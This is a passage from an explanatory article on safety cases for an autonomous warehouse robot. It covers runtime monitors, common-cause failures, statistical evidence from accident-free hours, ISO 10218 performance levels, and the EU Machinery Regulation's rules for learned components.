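The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, treats these as different hazards. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that in transient contact the robot pushes a person who can move away, while in quasi-static contact it clamps the person or a body part. The 2025 edition limits both force and pressure, since a sharp edge can injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. The warehouse robot needs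 a further property for clamping, perhaps that the motors stop pushing within a fixed time after the force exceeds a limit.

An assessor should ask for a list that links each hazard to a property, a design feature or a reason for accepting the risk. Some hazards will be hard to express in terms of the robot's messages. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where the worst outcomes included fire and explosion. A monitor on such a drone could check its distance from the walls, but that check wouldn't cover a damaged battery that ignites gas after a landing.

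### A verdict about messages

Even with a well-chosen property, a monitor's verdict is only as reliable as its data. Suppose a person steps in front of the warehouse robot while it is crossing spilled oil. The robot brakes after 0.3 s, its wheels lock, and it slides. The wheel sensors read 0 m/s, so the monitor records requirement B as met with a margin of 0.3 m/s, the largest possible for a robot that isn't reversing. If the robot decelerates at only 0.5 m/s² as it slides, it is still moving at 0.9 m/s at the deadline.

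A second source of speed data, such as successive laser scans, would reveal the problem. The monitor could compare the two speeds and raise an alarm if they differ widely. The comparison wouldn't show which speed was right, so the monitor should assume the higher one. It also fails if both sources are wrong in the same way, so adding a sensor that works on a different principle helps more than adding another of the same type.

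### When the robot and its monitor fail together

Redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. Suppose the robot's normal slow-down function fails in one dangerous encounter out of 1,000, and so does the monitor that backs it up. If the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter out of a million. But if 5% of each one's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a frozen computer, the joint failure rate is at least

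0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000,

which is 50 times as high. Improving the monitor's code wouldn't help, because the shared cause would remain.

The monitor designed earlier for requirement B has many such shared causes. If the slow-down function fails, the monitor can send its own command, but it relies on the same camera, detector, computer and brakes. The table compares it with a separate safety laser scanner wired to its own brake controller.

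| Failure | Does the monitor on the main computer help? | Does the separate scanner help? |
|---|---|---|
| The slow-down function crashes | Yes | Yes |
| The detector misses a person | No | Yes, if the person crosses the scanner's plane |
| The main computer freezes | No | Yes |
| The arm hangs in front of the scanner | Yes, if the camera has a clear view | Only if the scanner treats a blocked view as a danger |
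| The wheels slide on oil | No | No |

The fourth row connects the two requirements. An arm that is still unfolded may block the scanner, so a violation of requirement A can disable the main safeguard for requirement B. An assessor who reviewed each requirement alone would miss this. The mine-inspection project looked for such connections with a dependent failure analysis, a method for identifying single events that could defeat several safeguards at once.

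The scanner also has a serious drawback, because it measures distance but can't tell a person from a pallet. If it slowed the robot within 2 m of any object, the robot would crawl through every narrow aisle. Farrell and colleagues warn that badly chosen restrictions can make a system safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. A practical compromise is to have the scanner enforce a short stopping distance that grows with the robot's speed, and to use the camera for the earlier slow-down at 2 m. The independent scanner then prevents most collisions, but requirement B still depends on the learned detector.

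### An attacker who controls the messages

Deliberate interference is another shared cause of failure. Anyone who can alter the robot's messages can make the monitor falsely report compliance, and the stored log will later support the same conclusion. Proving the monitor's code correct does not prevent this.

The assessor should therefore ask who can send messages on the robot's network, how a node confirms where a message came from, and whether the robot's own software can rewrite the log. A stop circuit that accepts no commands from the network limits the damage. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, ISO 10218-1 also gained cybersecurity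 requirements in 2025, limited to those that affect safety.

### What a clean record shows

A manufacturer may offer a long record without accidents in place of a detailed argument. To see what such a record is worth, suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−λn).

The probability of a clean record over n hours is 5% when λn = ln 20, which is about 3. If the true rate λ were above 3/n, a clean record would have a probability of less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence.

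To show that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, the manufacturer needs three million hours of operation without one. That is about 342 years for one robot running nonstop, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 100. If each robot works one eight-hour shift a day, the total is more than 1,000 robot-years. A single dangerous failure increases the number of hours needed.

| Failures observed in n hours | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Hours needed to show less than one per million |
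|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

These figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If the warehouse records only half of them, the bound for a clean record doubles to 6/n. The monitor's own log is a poor substitute for accident reports and independent observation, because it records no failure when the detector misses a person.

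Counting hours can also overstate the amount of testing. On a night shift in an empty building, the robot satisfies requirement B the whole time because no one comes within 2 m. The number of encounters is more informative. In the earlier example, a real hazard occurred once every ten shifts, or every 80 hours. To keep missed hazards below one per million hours, the monitor may miss at most one hazard in 12,500. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 37,500 hazards without a miss. At one hazard every 80 hours, that again comes to three million hours.

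Fault injection could produce 37,500 hazards in 26 days at one a minute, but the result would apply only to hazards like the injected ones. A manufacturer can also combine a shorter record with proofs, component tests and analysis of the design. The 3/n rule limits only what the record can show alone.

### After an update or a move

The rule assumes a constant failure rate, which is hard to defend once the robot or its workplace changes. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the person detector every month. A fleet of 100 robots running continuously collects about 73,000 hours between updates. If only those hours count, the bound is 3/73,000, or about 41 failures per million hours. Running the fleet for more years would not bring the bound near one per million.

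Counting every earlier hour as evidence for the new detector would assume that it is at least as good as the old one in every situation that matters. But retraining can improve average performance while making the detector worse at recognising people who crouch. The manufacturer can keep more of its evidence if the safeguard is separate from the part that changes. A new detector doesn't alter the scanner's circuit, so the scanner's hardware record remains valid, though its coverage may have changed.

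Moving the robot causes a similar problem even if its software stays the same. Suppose the fleet has worked three million hours without a failure, but spent only 1% of that time near an open loading door in low sunlight. Those 30,000 hours show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below 100 per million hours. In a new warehouse where the robots spend half their time in those conditions, the overall rate could still be as high as 50 per million hours.

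Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that operating outside the original assumptions can invalidate earlier verification. Their example is people carrying umbrellas, who may be rare in the data used to develop and test a perception system. They propose continuous assurance, in which monitors and tests keep updating the safety case after deployment. For the warehouse robot, the safety case could state the permitted range of light, floors, loads and clothing, and a monitor could report when the robot leaves that range. As with hazards, this works only for conditions somebody thought to include.

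### What ISO 10218 requires of a safety function

Machinery standards set reliability targets for individual safety functions, such as stopping when a person enters a protected area. ISO 13849-1 grades these functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, with each level corresponding to a range of average dangerous failure rates. PL d requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, the same target as in the calculation above.

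Manufacturers calculate a stop circuit's failure rate from data on component failures, the amount of redundancy, and the share of its own faults that the circuit detects, rather than by running it for 342 years. They also follow a controlled design process to limit software mistakes. This approach works for relays, processors and scanners, whose random failures are reasonably well understood. It doesn't give the probability that a neural network overlooks a worker behind a pallet when every component is working as designed.

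The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for safety-related control functions generally. The 2025 edition assigns default levels to individual functions, as IBF Solutions describes:

| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c | Fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop | PL d | Fewer than 1 |
| Reduced speed, at most 0.25 m/s | PL d | Fewer than 1 |

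The emergency stop has a lower default level than the protective stop, which fits its role in the Machinery Regulation as a backup to other safeguards. Designers may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The new edition also separates very weak robots, which usually need only PL b, from all others.

If the monitor for requirement B is part of a PL d function, the whole path from the camera through the detector, computer and motor link to the brakes would have to meet PL d as a whole. A certified brake at the end of that path doesn't raise an ordinary ROS 2 node to PL d.

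ISO 10218 doesn't cover every part of the warehouse robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard's first part, treats a robot as an incomplete machine, so the second part has to cover the finished application. The first part also excludes consumer robots and service robots in places open to the public. For the wheeled base, ISO has prepared a working draft on industrial mobile robots that travel on the ground, but that draft leaves industrial trucks to ISO 3691-4. The manufacturer has to establish which documents apply before claiming that the robot complies. It should also justify the 0.3 m/s in requirement B, since the reduced speed in ISO 10218 is lower, although ISO wrote that limit for robot applications rather than for driving.

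### Learned components under European law

In September 2026, the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows them can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements they cover. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer who sells a robot after that date should check which standards the Commission has listed under the new law.

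Several of the Regulation's requirements closely match the warehouse robot's problems. If a part must be in a particular position for safe travel, the machine's movement must depend on that position, unless this creates other risks. Requirement A applies the same principle to the arm. Brakes must ensure safety on every floor and with every load the manufacturer allows, so a safety case can't assume braking at 1 m/s² if the permitted conditions include a dusty floor that allows only 0.8 m/s². The control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.

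For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the European Union adds further conditions:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year.

The manufacturer also has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine itself, as it learns, may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. A robot that gradually raised its own alarm threshold to reduce unnecessary stops could break this rule.

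A runtime monitor can supply some of these records if it stores the sensor readings and software version along with each verdict. The Regulation separately requires a log of safety software versions, available for five years after each upload. Such a log also shows which version was running during which operating hours, as the 3/n calculation requires.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which a third party must assess conformity. Two concern machine learning: safety components whose self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. A person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse and triggers the protective stop clearly resembles these categories. It is less clear whether the wording covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. The manufacturer should settle this with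 an assessment body early, because the answer may determine whether the detector or the scanner should trigger the stop.

The rules for learned components are still changing. In July 2026, the European Union moved the detailed AI safety requirements for machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on suitable standards under the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that the Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

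### Walking robots and aircraft

Standards for walking robots are less developed. ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics*, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled designs. It applies only where the public has no general access, and a second part on complete applications is to follow. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, so a safety case for a humanoid robot can't yet rely on a finished version. The safety case also needs a particularly strong fifth link, because a robot that loses power may fall on someone.

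Research gives only limited help with this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021. Most focused on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity and standards, and current research lagged in applying the main safety standards.

Aviation has given monitors a more formal role. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, published in 2021 and still active in March 2026) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a complex function. Its architecture follows the same idea as Simplex, with an input manager that prepares data for the monitor. An aircraft maker could use an autopilot whose source code is unavailable, or change the autopilot after certification with less need for a new approval.

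The practice still requires assurance before flight. A safety assessment sets the design assurance level that the runtime assurance system's components must meet, and engineers must verify the system's requirements, so most of the work moves from the autopilot to the parts that supervise it. The practice also leaves hardware and software integration to be considered separately, although a fault in a shared computer or power supply could disable both the autopilot and its monitor.

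### How much weight monitoring can bear

ASTM gives monitoring its strongest role, as a main way to assure the safety of functions that manufacturers can't certify by traditional methods. As with Simplex, the practical benefit is that engineers can improve the complex function without having to prove again that the system is protected from its mistakes.

Whether this transfers to a ground robot depends on how the monitor detects that the robot is close to danger. One of the ASTM practice's examples is a system that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground. With reliable terrain data and a reliable position estimate, such a monitor doesn't need to recognise anything in a camera image. A monitor for Requirement B does, because people move and aren't on any map. If it can detect people only with the same kind of network it is supposed to supervise, the hardest part of the problem, detecting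 people reliably, remains unsolved.

Farrell and colleagues are more cautious in their June 2026 paper, which is based on a 2024 workshop with 30 participants. They see a growing need for monitors that complement static analysis. In one of their cases, the robot BERT 2 hands table legs to a person and should release a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The developers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, using the results of each to improve the models or requirements in the others.

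The workshop also pointed out that this approach lacks a settled way to combine the evidence in one argument. Farrell and colleagues ask whether different techniques even verify the same property. For requirement A they might not, because the proof relies on the arm's own report, the monitor on joint angles, and the physical test on how far the arm sticks out. Unless someone shows that these three meanings of "folded" agree, all three checks could succeed while the arm still blocks the scanner.

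The nuclear inspection project in the workshop report sets the strictest requirement. Its robot takes photographs in areas with radioactive material, and the proposed architecture runs an intelligent safety system in parallel with the control system. The two must be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to be reliable. The project also uses runtime verification, but a monitor on the robot's main computer would not meet this requirement. The injection tests on the RAVEN II, which had no hardware check on its motor commands, also support keeping the safety system separate.

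Independent hardware costs money, adds weight and may stop the robot unnecessarily, so it isn't justified for every property. The decision should depend on the potential harm and on whether the same fault could make both the robot and its monitor fail. A monitor that only prevents the robot from delivering a box to the wrong station can run on the main computer. An assessor should reject a safety case for requirement B that relies on the ROS monitor alone, because one missed detection would make both the robot and its monitor fail. The case is much stronger if the ROS monitor slows the robot early, a separate scanner can stop it before a collision, and the manufacturer has tested the brakes on the worst permitted floor.

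For requirement A, a proof of the task manager and a monitor that blocks every other driving request may be enough. The assessor should first ask for a demonstration in which the arm hangs in front of the scanner and something tells the robot to drive. If the robot stays still, the second safeguard works when the first one fails. If it moves, the manufacturer has to fix the scanner's response before any record of the monitor's verdicts can count as evidence that the robot is safe.
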